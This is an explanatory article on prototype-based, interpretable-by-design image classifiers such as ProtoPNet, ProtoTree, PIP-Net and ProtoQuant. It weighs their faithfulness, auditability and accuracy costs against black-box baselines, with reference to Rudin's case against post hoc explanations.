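# Case-Based Reasoning Architectures as a Route to Auditable AI

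## Case-based reasoning and what an audit asks of a model

Case-based reasoning solves a new problem by finding a similar past problem and reusing or adapting its solution. Computer scientists have built programs that work this way since the early 1980s, and in the late 2010s researchers applied the idea to neural networks, the kind of program behind modern image recognition and chatbots. Some of these networks classify a photograph by comparing it with stored examples, which they display next to the answer. Such a network might label a bird a sparrow because its head looks like the head of a sparrow in a stored photograph. An auditor, who has to check a system without having built it, can read the reason for each answer from the comparison if the comparison actually produces the answer.

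### Four steps

Suppose a car stalls at red lights, but only when the engine is warm. The mechanic remembers a car from last month that did the same because of a dirty air valve. She cleans this car's valve and takes the car for a drive. It still stalls, so she checks again and replaces a cracked hose she finds next to the valve. She will remember both cars the next time a warm engine stalls.

*Case-Based Reasoning* (Aamodt and Plaza, 1994) divides this kind of problem solving into a cycle of four steps: retrieve, reuse, revise and retain. The mechanic retrieved a similar case from memory, reused its solution, revised the solution when the test drive failed, and retained the result for next time. In the paper's example, a patient reminds a physician of one he treated two weeks earlier, and he reuses that diagnosis. The reminder has to come from a similarity in important symptoms and not,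 say, in hair colour. This condition matters because a program that retrieves a past case because of hair colour can still present it as a precedent, and the precedent may look convincing.

Some early case-based programs recorded in words why a new case matched a stored one. PROTOS, which Ray Bareiss and Bruce Porter built at the University of Texas, stored its cases in a web of named features and categories. When a case had a feature that was not in the web, the program prompted the user to explain how it related to the rest. Neural networks have no such web, which makes them harder to audit.

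By Aamodt and Plaza's account, most of these networks are also marginal examples of case-based reasoning. A program that gives a new item the class of the most similar stored item cannot adapt a solution, and they did not regard a list of values with a class label as a typical case. By that standard, an image classifier with stored examples performs about half the cycle, because it retrieves and reuses cases but does not revise solutions or retain new cases after training.

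### From pixels to prototypes

A neural network is a long chain of simple calculations with a very large number of adjustable values. During training, a procedure runs examples with known answers through the network and adjusts the values until the errors shrink. Nobody writes the resulting rules, and they are hard to work out from the values.

The backbone is the large part of the network that converts an image into a vector, which is a list of numbers, or often into a grid of vectors, one for each region of the image. A vector of a few hundred numbers gives a point in a space with a few hundred dimensions, just as two numbers give a point on a map. This space is called the latent space. If training has gone well, images that belong together end up near each other in it.

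K-nearest neighbours, the classic way to classify by similarity, finds the k training examples closest to a new one and gives it their most common label. *Interpretable Machine Learning* (Rudin, Chen and colleagues, 2021) notes two weaknesses of this method: it has to compute many distances, and the nearest neighbours may represent their class poorly, so showing them to a person explains little. Prototypes address both problems. A prototype is a stored vector, tied to one or more training examples, that the model compares with every new input. In 2018, Li and colleagues built a network that classified handwritten digits using 15 prototypes. It labelled one image a 6 because the image's vector was close to three prototypes of handwritten 6s.

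Comparing whole things with whole things is often clumsy. Rudin and colleagues give the example of a recipe for strawberry cheesecake, which resembles a plain cheesecake recipe in one part and a strawberry pancake recipe in another, and neither of them overall. Part-prototype models therefore compare pieces of an input with prototypes that stand for pieces, such as a beak or a wing. The best known is ProtoPNet, a bird classifier from 2019. In models of this family the last calculation is usually a weighted sum. If s₁, s₂ and so on are the similarities between the input and each prototype, and w₁, w₂ and so on are the weights that tie those prototypes to a class, then

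score for the class = w₁s₁ + w₂s₂ + w₃s₃ + …

and the class with the highest score wins. A person can check this arithmetic by hand, given the similarities.

The similarities themselves are another matter. Rudin and colleagues point out that learning a latent space and learning a measure of distance are mathematically the same thing. Write φ(x) for the vector that the backbone computes from an input x. The distance between two inputs is then

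d(x₁, x₂) = ‖φ(x₁) − φ(x₂)‖,

and since training shapes φ, training also settles what counts as similar. Two photographs may lie close together because of shape or colour, or because of something for which nobody has a word. Rudin and colleagues concede that a person may be unable to understand the whole route from image to vector. Their claim is more modest: a person can look at the result and verify that the network has picked out the right feature. Whether people can in fact do this is something experiments have to settle.

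### Interpretable by design, or explained afterwards

Most explanations of neural networks are post hoc, meaning that a separate method produces them after the model is finished. In a model that is interpretable by design, the explanation is a step in the model's own computation. The best-known argument for preferring interpretable models is *Stop Explaining Black Box Machine Learning Models for High Stakes Decisions*, by the computer scientist Cynthia Rudin (2018; journal version 2019). She argues against courts, hospitals or lenders using black boxes for decisions that change people's lives. A black box is a model that is either too complicated for anyone to understand or a trade secret.

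Rudin uses "post hoc explanation" to mean a second, simpler model that imitates a black-box model. She argues that if the imitation were perfect, the original would be unnecessary. The explanation must therefore be wrong in some cases, and a user does not know which. An explanation model that agrees with the black box 90% of the time is wrong in one case out of ten, which undermines confidence in the other nine.

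Agreement is also too weak a test, because two models can produce the same outputs in different ways. Rudin's example is COMPAS, a proprietary score that US courts use in bail and parole decisions. The news organisation ProPublica fitted a simple model to the scores, found that its model depended on race, and concluded that COMPAS did too. But age and criminal history correlate with race in the data, so a model that uses race can reproduce the scores of one that does not. Rudin thinks it entirely possible that COMPAS does not depend on race except through its correlation with age and criminal history. An explanation is faithful if it correctly identifies what the output depended on. ProPublica's model matched the scores accurately but may not have been faithful.

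These points matter mainly if interpretable models can be as accurate as black boxes. Rudin calls the supposed trade-off between accuracy and interpretability a myth. COMPAS takes more than 130 factors, but on data from Broward County, Florida, a list of three if-then rules about age, sex and past offences predicts new arrests about as well. More generally, she argues that when the data allow many different models to be almost equally accurate, at least one of them is likely to be one that people can understand. She suggests that legislators ban black boxes for certain high-stakes decisions where an interpretable model performs equally well.

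The argument relies heavily on the three-rule list, which is very different from a neural network. Its inputs, such as age and number of arrests, are already meaningful, whereas the individual pixels of a photograph are not. For images, Rudin's evidence was the prototype network, which she reported to be roughly as accurate as the black box it came from. A reader can understand the whole rule list but only the last step of a prototype network, because the earlier steps use the same kind of backbone as any black box.

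The logical point has limits too. It is strong against explanations that imitate a whole model, but much weaker against narrower claims, which can be true without replacing anything. For example, researchers can alter one internal component of a network and measure how the output changes. *Towards Intrinsic Interpretability of Large Language Models* (2026), a survey, holds that post hoc methods share a basic weakness because they rely on approximations, but grants that interventions of this kind partly make up for it. Those who want to keep their black boxes hope to improve the explanations in this way, but *Data over dialogue* (2025) judges that hope premature, at least for medicine. In *Scaling Inherently Interpretable Language Models*, Madsen, Ismail and colleagues (2026) restate the argument for interpretability by design and apply it to language models. They argue that a probe, a small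 classifier trained on a model's internal vectors, may show that information is present but does not establish that the model uses it. They work at Guide Labs, which builds models of the kind they recommend.

A more radical objection is that explanation is the wrong thing to ask for. Ghassemi, Oakden-Rayner and Beam (2021), in *The false hope of current approaches to explainable artificial intelligence*, reviewed the failures of explanation methods in decisions about individual patients. They recommend rigorous validation, on both the developers' own data and data from elsewhere, as a more direct way to the same goals, and they caution against requiring explainability for clinical use. The philosopher Alex John London, in *Artificial Intelligence and Black-Box Medical Decisions*, came to a similar view by looking at how doctors already work. Physicians often prescribe treatments without knowing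 why they help, and patients accept this because trials have shown that the treatments work. Even *“Just” accuracy?*, a paper that favours explainability on grounds of fairness, calls the argument compelling. *To explain or not to explain?*, a paper on decision support for clinicians, adds a practical worry, citing experimental evidence that explanations can make wrong predictions harder to spot.

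Rudin recounts how Zech and colleagues found that their network for reading chest X-rays was picking up on the word "portable" printed in the image, which described the equipment rather than the patient's lungs. Relying on that word could have improved the network's accuracy in tests on more images from the same hospitals. Tests at a hospital with different equipment would probably have shown a drop in accuracy, as Ghassemi and colleagues would expect, but not its cause. An explanation could have identified the word, and Rudin accepts that even a post hoc explanation would have done so. The example therefore supports explanations in general more than the kind she advocates. Testing and explanation seem complementary here, and Rudin and colleagues accept that some uses need no interpretability, such as advertising or tasks where a person can check and correct the result afterwards.

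The distinction between interpretability by design and explanations added afterwards is also less sharp than Rudin's argument needs. Sokol and Vogt (2023), in *(Un)reasonable Allure of Ante-hoc Interpretability for High-stakes Domains*, call it vague because a transparent model may still need further processing before it yields a usable explanation. A prototype, for example, is a vector that software has to turn into a picture before a person can inspect it, and that step can go wrong even when the model computes correctly.

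### Five questions

An auditor can therefore conclude little from the label "interpretable by design" and has to examine what a given system provides. Five questions cover most of what the auditor needs to check.

1. Does the displayed evidence determine the output, or does the display leave something out? This is the question of faithfulness. A model may show its closest prototypes while another part of its internal state, the residual, bypasses them and still affects the output.

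2. Can a person tell what a prototype stands for, and see the claimed resemblance? A picture of a wing could stand for its colour, its bars or its outline. If the auditor has to guess, the explanation is partly the auditor's own.

3. Can someone find a faulty prototype and remove it? A spurious prototype stands for something that goes along with the right answer in the training data but has nothing to do with the task. Rudin and colleagues imagine a mammogram classifier with a prototype for text, such as patient numbers left on some of the images. They warn that simply deleting it may leave one class with fewer prototypes than another and so bias the model.

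4. Do people decide better, or predict the model better, with the explanation than without it? Nicolson, Bradburn and colleagues (2025), in *The human factor in explainable artificial intelligence*, use the word simulatability for how well users can predict a model's output from its explanations. They regard tests with real people on real tasks as the gold standard, and note that such studies are comparatively few.

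5. What does the design cost in accuracy? The fair comparison is with a black-box baseline, a standard model with the same backbone and the same training data but no prototypes.

A system can do well on one of these and badly on another. Even a perfectly faithful explanation is of little use to someone who cannot tell what it depicts, and users may find a display helpful even if it has little to do with the computation.

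### Where the research lies

The evidence on these questions is lopsided. *This looks like what?* (Elhadri, Michalski and colleagues, 2025) surveys work on part-prototype models from 2019 to 2024. From 1,032 papers that cite ProtoPNet, it selects the 45 that present, apply or evaluate such models and appeared in one of 17 leading journals and conferences.

| Type of data | Papers |
|---|---|
| Images | 37 |
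| Sequences | 3 |
| Text | 2 |
| Graphs | 1 |
| Sound | 1 |
| Video | 1 |

The search favours images somewhat, because ProtoPNet is an image classifier and text papers that don't cite it would be missed, but 37 against two is still a wide gap. Elhadri and colleagues also found that researchers rarely test explanations with experts on real tasks because doing so is expensive. They list uncompetitive accuracy as one reason so few people use these models, which is hard to reconcile with Rudin's report of near-equal performance.

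The gap may exist partly because the basic idea is easy to state for images. A visual prototype is a part of the picture that a person could name, such as a feather. Even so, Elhadri and colleagues see no agreement on how large that part should be. It could be a barb, the feather it belongs to, or the whole wing. In text, the matching unit might be a word, a phrase or a whole sentence, and the field has no settled definition.

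## ProtoPNet: classifying birds by comparing parts

ProtoPNet's backbone turns a photograph into a 7 by 7 grid of vectors. A part is whatever one cell of the grid represents, so the grid determines how large a part is. Chen, Li and colleagues introduced the design in *This Looks Like That* (2018) and presented it at NeurIPS in 2019. Many later part-prototype models for images modify this design, and *Beyond L₂* (2026), which deals with explanations for a range of these models, still starts from ProtoPNet's formulas.

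The task is to name a bird's species from a photograph. The CUB-200-2011 dataset contains almost 12,000 photographs of 200 species, some of which differ only in small details such as a wing bar. Chen and colleagues trained ProtoPNet with only the species labels. Some other models for this dataset also learned from annotations showing where each bird's parts are, but ProtoPNet's training had to find useful parts without them.

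### From whole images to parts

The same group's earlier digit classifier, which had 15 prototypes, compared whole images (Li, Liu and colleagues, 2017, *Deep Learning for Case-Based Reasoning through Prototypes*). It used an autoencoder, a pair of networks that learn together. The encoder compresses an image into a short vector, and the decoder reconstructs the image from that vector. In this classifier, the encoder reduced the 784 pixels of a handwritten digit to 40 numbers. The network compared these numbers with the prototypes, and the decoder could turn each prototype into a picture.

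Two terms in the training objective kept the prototypes meaningful. The first pulled every prototype towards at least one training image, and the second pulled every training image towards at least one prototype. Li and colleagues also trained a network on pictures of cars, and when they left out the first term, the decoded prototypes no longer looked like real pictures.

On these easy tasks, the design barely reduced accuracy. The digit classifier got 99.22% of the test images right, compared with 99.23% for an ordinary network. On the car images, where the task was to name the angle of view, the prototype network scored 93.5% and its black-box baseline 94.2%, a difference of one picture in a test set of 154.

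The decoder was the weak point. Its prototypes are generated images, not real ones, and Chen and colleagues report that decoders fail to produce realistic prototypes for natural photographs. Even on simple images, the prototypes needed interpretation. The car prototypes all had the same average colour, which Li and colleagues took as a sign that colour did not matter for identifying a car's angle. One digit prototype looked like a 2, but its weights tied it more closely to 7 and 8.

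Each prototype in ProtoPNet represents part of an image and belongs to one species. ProtoPNet has no decoder, and the picture shown with each prototype is a crop from a training photograph.

### Following one photograph

The backbone converts a photograph of a clay-coloured sparrow, scaled to 224 by 224 pixels, into 49 vectors, one for each cell of the 7 by 7 grid. Chen and colleagues call these vectors patches, and each contains 128, 256 or 512 numbers, depending on the version of the network. The network also stores 2,000 prototypes, ten for each species, which are vectors of the same length as the patches.

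For each patch z and each prototype p, the network computes the squared distance

d² = (z₁ − p₁)² + (z₂ − p₂)² + (z₃ − p₃)² + …

which makes 98,000 distances for one photograph. It converts each distance into a similarity:

similarity = log((d² + 1) / (d² + ε))

The logarithm is natural, and ε is a small constant that keeps the fraction finite when the distance is zero. With ε = 0.0001, squared distances of 0.1, 1 and 4 give similarities of about 2.40, 0.69 and 0.22. A perfect match gives about 9.21, the highest possible value. The curve is steep near zero and almost flat further out. Reducing the squared distance from 4 to 1 adds less than 0.5 to the similarity, while reducing it from 0.1 to 0 adds almost 7.

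Each prototype now has 49 similarities, one for each patch, and the network keeps only the highest. This maximum measures how strongly the part is present somewhere in the photograph. A head prototype can therefore match a head anywhere in the photograph, and the rest of the calculation does not use the match's location.

In the last step, the network multiplies each prototype's similarity by a weight and adds up the results for each species. The example below uses invented numbers for two species with two prototypes each.

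| Species | Prototype | Squared distance to closest patch | Similarity | Weight | Points |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Clay-coloured sparrow | Head | 0.1 | 2.40 | 1.2 | 2.88 |
| Clay-coloured sparrow | Wing | 4 | 0.22 | 1.0 | 0.22 |
| Brewer's sparrow | Head | 1 | 0.69 | 1.1 | 0.76 |
| Brewer's sparrow | Wing | 1 | 0.69 | 1.1 | 0.76 |

The clay-coloured sparrow wins by 3.10 points to 1.52. A formula called softmax converts the scores into probabilities, and if these were the only two species, the clay-coloured sparrow would get about 83%. It wins even though Brewer's sparrow is closer overall, with squared distances totalling 2 rather than 4.1, because one very close match adds more to the score than two moderate ones. Someone comparing the pictures by eye might well weigh the matches differently.

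Chen and colleagues show part of a score sheet for a photograph of a red-bellied woodpecker. The bird's head has a similarity of 6.499 to one of the head prototypes for that species. Multiplying this by the prototype's weight of 1.180 gives 7.669 points. A wing prototype adds 4.950 and another prototype adds 4.310. The total for the red-bellied woodpecker, across all prototypes, is 32.736 points. The red-cockaded woodpecker gets 16.886, and the best match shown for it contributes only 2.565.

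The three matches shown for the red-bellied woodpecker add up to 16.929 points, only slightly more than half of its total, so an auditor who sees only those matches misses much of the evidence. The full sheet contains all of it, because the similarities to the prototypes are the last layer's only input. The sheet is therefore highly faithful to how the model computes the score, provided that the auditor gets all of it and takes the similarities as given. It is much less certain that matching patches also look alike to a person. *This Looks Like That... Does it?* (2021) reports that ordinary JPEG compression can drastically lower the similarity between patches that look the same to people.

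Chen and colleagues contrast their score sheets with attention maps, which highlight the regions of an image that a network relies on. An attention map may show that the head mattered, but not why the head suggested a woodpecker. ProtoPNet adds a past example for comparison, so an auditor can dispute the resemblance.

### Training the backbone and the prototypes

Training has three stages, and Chen and colleagues can repeat the cycle. In the first stage, the backbone and the prototypes change together while the weights of the last layer stay fixed. At the start, each prototype has a weight of 1 for its own species and −0.5 for the other 199. If a patch of a sparrow lies close to a woodpecker prototype, the sparrow's score drops. The procedure minimises

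classification error + λ₁ × clustering + λ₂ × separation

where λ₁ and λ₂ are numbers that set the importance of the two extra terms.

The clustering term is the smallest squared distance between any patch of a training photograph and any prototype of its own species, averaged over all the photographs. The separation term is the same average for prototypes of other species, but with a minus sign. If a photograph's closest prototype of the right species is at a squared distance of 0.1 and its closest prototype of a wrong species is at 4, the photograph contributes 0.1 to clustering and −4 to separation. Lower totals are better, so training draws each photograph towards prototypes of its own species and pushes it away from the others.

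The separation term, which was new in prototype learning, discourages prototypes for features that several species share. If many sparrows have streaked brown backs, a prototype for such a back will lie close to image patches from other species, which raises the loss. The remaining prototypes should show what sets a species apart, which is not always its most noticeable feature.

The clustering term is easy to satisfy because it requires only one patch near one of the ten prototypes, even if the other nine aren't useful. Elhadri and colleagues note that fixing the number of prototypes per class, as ProtoPNet does, leads to many redundant ones.

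Neither term is specific to birds. If one species usually appears over water, a patch of water can satisfy both terms as well as a wing can. Chen and colleagues noticed that prototypes whose nearest training patches came from a mixture of species usually represented background, and they could prune these prototypes automatically. This pruning would not remove a prototype of a background that appears with only one species.

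### Projection onto training photographs

After the first stage, a prototype is a point in the latent space that may not match any real image. The second stage, projection, replaces each prototype with the nearest patch from the training photographs of its species. The prototype is then identical to the vector for one cell of one photograph.

To display the prototype, the software still has to choose a region of that photograph. It computes the prototype's similarity to all 49 patches, enlarges the resulting similarity map to the size of the photograph, and draws the smallest rectangle that encloses the top 5% of pixels. That is about 2,500 pixels, enough to fill a 50-by-50 square. If they are scattered, the rectangle is larger and includes areas with low similarity. *On the Interpretability of Part-Prototype Based Classifiers* (Davoodi, Mohammadizadehsamakosh and Komeili, 2023) shows a case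 in which the similarity was high only on the background, but the rectangle also included part of the subject.

Projection gives each prototype a source, an original photograph that an auditor can look up. Without projection, the picture next to a prototype would only approximate the vector used in the calculation. The auditor can check the photograph's label, and if it is wrong, she knows which prototype to distrust. She can also see what else was in the frame, such as a branch or a feeder, that might explain the match better than the bird does.

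Moving the prototypes could change the network's answers, and Chen and colleagues prove a theorem that limits the damage. The theorem applies to a photograph that the network classified correctly before projection, and it has several conditions:

- Every species has the same number of prototypes, m.
- Each prototype has a weight of 1 for its own species and 0 for all others.
- The patch closest to each prototype stays the same after projection.
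- Each prototype moves only a short way compared with its distance from that patch. A number δ between 0 and 1 sets the limit.
- For the correct species, the closest patches are within a distance of √(1 − δ) of the prototypes.

Under these conditions, the score of the correct species falls by at most

Δ = m × log((1 + δ)(2 − δ))

and the score of any other species rises by at most the same amount. If the correct species was ahead by at least 2Δ before projection, it stays ahead.

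With ten prototypes per species, the required lead of 2Δ is large, between 13.9 and 16.2 points depending on δ. The two woodpeckers on the published score sheet are 15.85 points apart, which is enough for some values of δ but not for others. The bound is also loose, because the theorem still requires a lead of almost 14 points as δ approaches zero, when the prototypes can hardly move at all. The theorem's conditions require the weights for other species to be 0, but in the first round of training they are −0.5.

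The theorem is therefore more a reason to expect projection to be harmless than a guarantee for a particular photograph, and it concerns only accuracy. The explanation is faithful because the network uses the projected prototypes from then on. If projection changes an answer, the score sheet changes too.

The third stage adjusts only the weights of the last layer, leaving the backbone and the prototypes fixed. Chen and colleagues use a penalty to push the weights between each prototype and species other than its own towards zero. They want to avoid reasoning by elimination, in which the model assigns a bird to one species because it does not look like another. Because only the last layer changes, the optimization problem is convex, so the procedure cannot get stuck in a solution that is only locally best.

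To see whether the finished prototypes stand for parts that a person would recognise, Chen and colleagues looked for the patches closest to a few of them. For one prototype, these were all heads of black-footed albatrosses. For another, they were all yellow stripes on the wings of golden-winged warblers. Chen and colleagues write that this pattern generally holds, but they chose to give examples rather than measure it. The examples are encouraging, but an auditor would also want to see the failures.

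### Accuracy in 2019

Chen and colleagues trained ProtoPNet with six standard backbones. For each backbone, they also trained a black-box baseline on the same photographs. The figures are averages over three runs.

| Backbone | ProtoPNet | Black-box baseline | Difference (points) |
|---|---|---|---|
| VGG-16 | 76.1% | 74.6% | +1.5 |
| VGG-19 | 78.0% | 75.1% | +2.9 |
| ResNet-34 | 79.2% | 82.3% | −3.1 |
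| ResNet-152 | 78.0% | 81.5% | −3.5 |
| DenseNet-121 | 80.2% | 80.5% | −0.3 |
| DenseNet-161 | 80.1% | 82.2% | −2.1 |

Rudin, who co-wrote the paper, reported near-equal accuracy, which is a fair but slightly generous summary of the table. ProtoPNet beat its baseline only with the two VGG backbones, which had the weakest baselines. The most accurate network was the ResNet-34 baseline, which scored 2.1 points higher than the best ProtoPNet.

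Chen and colleagues obtained these results on photographs cropped to the bird, using bounding boxes that come with the dataset. On full photographs, accuracy fell from 78.0% to 72.7% for the VGG-19 version and from 80.1% to 75.7% for the DenseNet-161 version. Cropping also removes much of the background, which prototypes might otherwise represent instead of the bird. Anyone using the network on new photographs has to draw the boxes or accept the lower accuracy.

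Adding up the scores of three ProtoPNets with different backbones raised the accuracy on cropped photographs to 84.8%, close to the 85.1% of B-CNN, a strong black-box model of the time. The combined model still classifies by adding up prototype scores, but it has 6,000 prototypes. The comparison somewhat favours ProtoPNet, since combining several networks usually improves black-box models too. On full photographs, three combined ProtoPNets reached 80.8%, while MA-CNN, a model that highlights parts but has no stored examples, reached 86.5%.

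Results were similar on Stanford Cars, a dataset of 196 car models, where ProtoPNet stayed within 3 points of its baselines and a combination of three networks reached 91.4%. Later work improved on the bird results. *This Looks Better than That* (2024) did so with little more than better tuning and a similarity measure based on angles instead of distances.

### ProtoTree: one decision at a time

A ProtoPNet explanation is long. The sheet for a single species has ten rows, and a complete account of one classification involves all 2,000 prototypes. *Neural Prototype Trees for Interpretable Fine-grained Image Recognition* (Nauta, van Bree and Seifert, 2020) kept the patches and the projection but replaced the weighted sum with a decision tree.

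Each branching point of the tree, or node, has one prototype. A photograph goes right if the prototype's part is present and left if it is absent, until it reaches a leaf, which gives the species. In one example, a photograph showing a red chest, a black wing and no black stripe near the eye reaches the leaf for the scarlet tanager. Each prototype no longer belongs to a single species, so all the birds with white chests can share a node.

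During training, the tree is soft, which means that every photograph goes both ways at every node, in different proportions. The share that goes right is

exp(−d)

where d is the distance from the prototype to the closest patch, this time not squared. At a distance of 0.1, about 90% of the photograph goes right, and at a distance of 2 about 14%. Multiplying the shares along a path gives the weight of the leaf at its end. The prediction is the weighted average of the species probabilities in all the leaves. Training needs this softness because it works by small adjustments, and a strict yes or no usually does not respond to them.

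A soft tree is hard to read because every leaf contributes to every answer, so Nauta and colleagues make it strict after training. One way is to send a photograph right whenever the right branch's share is above one half, which happens when the distance is below about 0.69. The strict tree then agrees with the soft one on 98.7% of the test photographs. Choosing the leaf with the largest weight raises agreement to 99.9%, with almost no loss of accuracy.

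The tree is also much smaller than a ProtoPNet. The version for birds starts with 511 prototypes, but many of its leaves end up with nearly equal probabilities for all species, so they don't help identify the bird. Pruning them leaves about 202 prototypes. A photograph's path through the tree includes eight of these on average and at most nine. Projection takes place once, after training, and Nauta and colleagues measured an accuracy of 82.19% before it and 82.20% after. In this model, at least, the prototypes were already so close to real patches that replacing them made almost no difference.

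Nauta and colleagues compare their 82.2% with 79.2% for ProtoPNet, but the two networks had different backbones. ProtoTree used a ResNet-50 already trained on iNaturalist, a collection of plant and animal photographs. The ProtoPNet figure is for a smaller ResNet-34 trained on the general-purpose ImageNet collection. On the car dataset, where both networks started from ImageNet, ProtoTree led by only half a point. Some of the gain on birds may therefore come from the backbone rather than the tree. Five trees together reached 87.2% on birds, about the same as the best black-box model in the comparison, and a user would have to follow at most 45 decisions.

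In a strict tree, a single wrong turn sends the photograph into the wrong branch, and later nodes often cannot correct it, whereas in a sum several good matches can outweigh a bad one. An auditor can easily locate the wrong turn by following the path and checking each node. Left turns are harder to check because they depend on a part being absent, so there is no matching region to inspect. A photograph of a red-throated bird may go left at a node for red throats if the bird's head is turned away.

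The nodes near the top of the tree matter most, because every photograph passes through them. Nauta and colleagues found that the prototypes at these nodes were sometimes less clear than those further down, probably because a single patch has to divide all the species into two groups. Other prototypes were clear but had little to do with birds. One separated gray catbirds from black terns by the presence of a green leaf, since the terns in the training photographs usually appear against sky or water. Nauta and colleagues consider it an advantage that the tree makes such a bias visible, and they suggest that a person could replace the prototype with a better patch by hand.

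## From bird species to ImageNet: the cost in accuracy

In 2019, ProtoPNet's accuracy on birds ranged from 3.5 points below its black-box baselines to 2.9 points above them. Over the next five years, researchers published many variants with higher scores, but they tuned their models differently, so it was hard to tell whether the designs were better or just better tuned.

### Tuning the original design

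A group at Duke University that includes Rudin tested this in *This Looks Better than That*. The group built ProtoPNeXt, a software framework with interchangeable parts from earlier models. A search program chose the hyperparameters, which are settings fixed before training, such as the number of prototypes per species and the weights of the clustering and separation terms. Each search took 12 computational days, or three calendar days with four models training in parallel.

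One change to the design mattered a great deal. The group replaced ProtoPNet's squared distance with cosine similarity,

cosine similarity = (z · p) / (‖z‖ ‖p‖)

which depends on the angle between a patch z and a prototype p but not on their lengths. The vectors (3, 0) and (1, 0) point the same way, so their cosine similarity is 1, the maximum. Their squared distance is 4, which ProtoPNet's formula converts into a similarity of only 0.22. With all six backbones, cosine models with the initial settings beat the best distance-based models that the search found.

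With a ResNet-50 backbone, the best cosine model classified 86.4% of the uncropped bird photographs correctly, matching the published figure for Deformable ProtoPNet, a more complicated variant. Earlier papers often had no separate validation set, so for comparison the group also picked a model by its score on the test photographs. That model reached 87.0%, the best result then reported for part-prototype models on uncropped birds, though picking a model this way inflates its score.

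A second search rewarded prototype quality as well as accuracy. It measured quality by how few prototypes a model had, how consistently each one responded to the same part of a bird, and how little image noise affected it. The most accurate model from this search scored 86.2%, only 0.2 points below the model tuned for accuracy alone. It used 253 prototypes, little more than one per species, and averaged 81.4 out of 100 on the three quality measures, compared with 67.6 for the model tuned for accuracy.

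With ResNet-50, the prototype model scored 7.5 points above the listed black-box baseline of 78.7%. That gap can't be attributed to prototypes alone, because the prototype model also had a 12-day search and a backbone already trained on iNaturalist. The paper reports no such search for the baseline and does not make clear whether its backbone was also trained on iNaturalist. With ResNet-34, which started from ImageNet, the tuned prototype model scored 74.4% and the baseline 76.0%.

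Other recent results are similar to those of 2019. *What You See is (Usually) What You Get* (2025) compares ProtoPNets with black boxes by balanced accuracy, the average of the accuracies for each class. ProtoPNet was 2.3 points ahead with VGG-16, the weakest backbone, and 3.5 points behind with DenseNet-161, the strongest. Some papers don't include a black box for comparison. *Diverse by Design* (Lin and Wright, 2026) reports 81.69% on birds with 2,000 prototypes, against 76.13% for ProtoPNet. This shows progress among prototype models, but not how much accuracy they lose by using prototypes.

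### PIP-Net: one prototype for each patch

A prototype can help separate classes without representing a single concept. Nauta, Schlötterer and colleagues illustrate this in *PIP-Net* (2023) with clip-art pictures of children who are happy if there is a sun or a dog. A network could classify these pictures accurately with a single prototype that responds to both suns and dogs, but someone who saw only a sun as an example of that prototype would misunderstand it.

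PIP-Net therefore starts by learning prototypes without class labels. The software alters each photograph in two different ways that leave it recognisable to a person. For every patch of each copy, the network computes a list of shares, one per prototype, which add up to 1. The loss for a patch is

−log(z′ · z″)

where z′ and z″ are the lists for the same patch in the two copies. Suppose there are two prototypes. If both lists are (0.9, 0.1), the loss is 0.20. If one of them is reversed, it rises to 1.71. Two lists of (0.5, 0.5) agree perfectly but still have a loss of 0.69. The loss is zero only if both copies of the patch belong entirely to the same prototype.

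The network could also bring this loss to zero by assigning every patch in every photograph to one prototype. To prevent that, a second term rewards the network for using each prototype at least once in every batch of training photographs.

Each of these prototypes is one of the network's outputs, rather than a stored vector like ProtoPNet's, and is illustrated by the training patches with the highest shares. There is no projection, so no prototype comes from a single photograph. The grid is also finer, with 26 by 26 or 28 by 28 patches instead of 7 by 7.

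PIP-Net classifies with a weighted sum, as ProtoPNet does, using each prototype's highest share in the image. The weights cannot be negative, so a prototype can only count in favour of a class. A short scoring sheet also needs most weights to be zero, but ordinary training does little to make them zero. If three classes score 1.2, 6.5 and 2.1, softmax already gives the second 98.3%. Reducing the other two scores to zero would raise that only to 99.7%.

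During training, PIP-Net converts each score s into log(s² + 1). The second class then gets 84.6%, and removing the other two scores would raise it to 95.6%, so deleting irrelevant weights helps much more. More than 99% of the weights end up at zero. A typical prediction by the bird version uses about ten of its 495 prototypes, four of which support the winning species.

After training, PIP-Net uses the plain sums, so if a photograph contains none of the prototypes, every class can score close to zero and the network can abstain. Nauta and colleagues set the thresholds of a model for cat and dog breeds so that it accepted 95% of pet photographs. It then wrongly accepted 0.9% of car photographs and 12.9% of bird photographs. Breeds missing from the training data would be harder to reject than cars.

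PIP-Net was considerably less accurate than comparable models without prototypes. With a ConvNeXt-Tiny backbone, it scored 84.3% on birds, while a later paper lists 88.4% for the same backbone without prototypes. On PartImageNet, which has 158 of ImageNet's classes, PIP-Net scored 85% with 262 prototypes, and a black-box ConvNeXt scored 91%. Nauta and colleagues left further tuning for later, so the six-point gap may overstate the loss in accuracy.

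### ProtoQuant: a codebook for 1,000 classes

The standard version of ImageNet has 1,000 classes, from ladybirds to clocks. With ten prototypes per class, a model would have 10,000 prototypes and make 490,000 comparisons for each photograph on a 7 by 7 grid. The comparisons are manageable, but retraining a large backbone together with the prototypes takes a lot of computing power. In *ComFe*, Mannix, Hodgkinson and Bondell (2024) doubted that the earlier designs would produce meaningful results on ImageNet even with enough computing power.

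Janusz, Wróbel and colleagues (2026), in *ProtoQuant*, avoid the retraining. They take a finished classifier, freeze its backbone and replace only the last layer. Training has two stages:

1. The software builds a codebook, a list of vectors that serve as prototypes, without using labels. It assigns each patch z to the code c with the highest cosine similarity and moves that code towards the patch by reducing ‖z − c‖². Over many patches, each code settles near the middle of a cluster.
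2. The codes stay fixed while the network learns non-negative weights that connect them to classes. Each patch divides its shares among the codes, and the highest share for each code goes into the sum, much as in PIP-Net.

Classes can share prototypes. For example, one of the prototypes that identify a daisy also matches patches from several other classes. A prototype lies among its training patches but need not be identical to any of them, so the pictures next to it show its neighbours rather than the prototype itself.

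On ImageNet, ProtoQuant scored 77.86% with ResNet-50, 3.0 points below the original classifier. The loss was 1.3 points with ConvNeXt-Large and 0.6 with ViT-B/16, a vision transformer, which divides an image into squares and computes the vector for each square using information from all the others. The loss would be 0.9 points compared with the usual version of ViT-B/16, which has a different last layer and scores 81.07%. InfoDisent, an earlier method for frozen backbones, lost 13 points with ResNet-50.

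Janusz and colleagues recommend ten codes per class as a rule of thumb, which would be about 10,000 for ImageNet. Each stage takes 30 passes through the training data on four high-end graphics processors with 96 gigabytes of memory each. Freezing the backbone roughly halves the training time. On birds, one pass took 11.5 seconds instead of 22.

The accuracy depends on using many codes. With a codebook of 3,000, the bird version scored 87.8%. When Janusz and colleagues kept only the ten codes with the highest weights for each species, accuracy fell to 67.2%. When they also adjusted the codes, it rose to 86.1%. They tested this pruning only on birds, and the ImageNet results are for unpruned models. A complete explanation of an ImageNet answer may therefore be much longer than one from PIP-Net, which uses four prototypes.

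### Prototypes on vision foundation models

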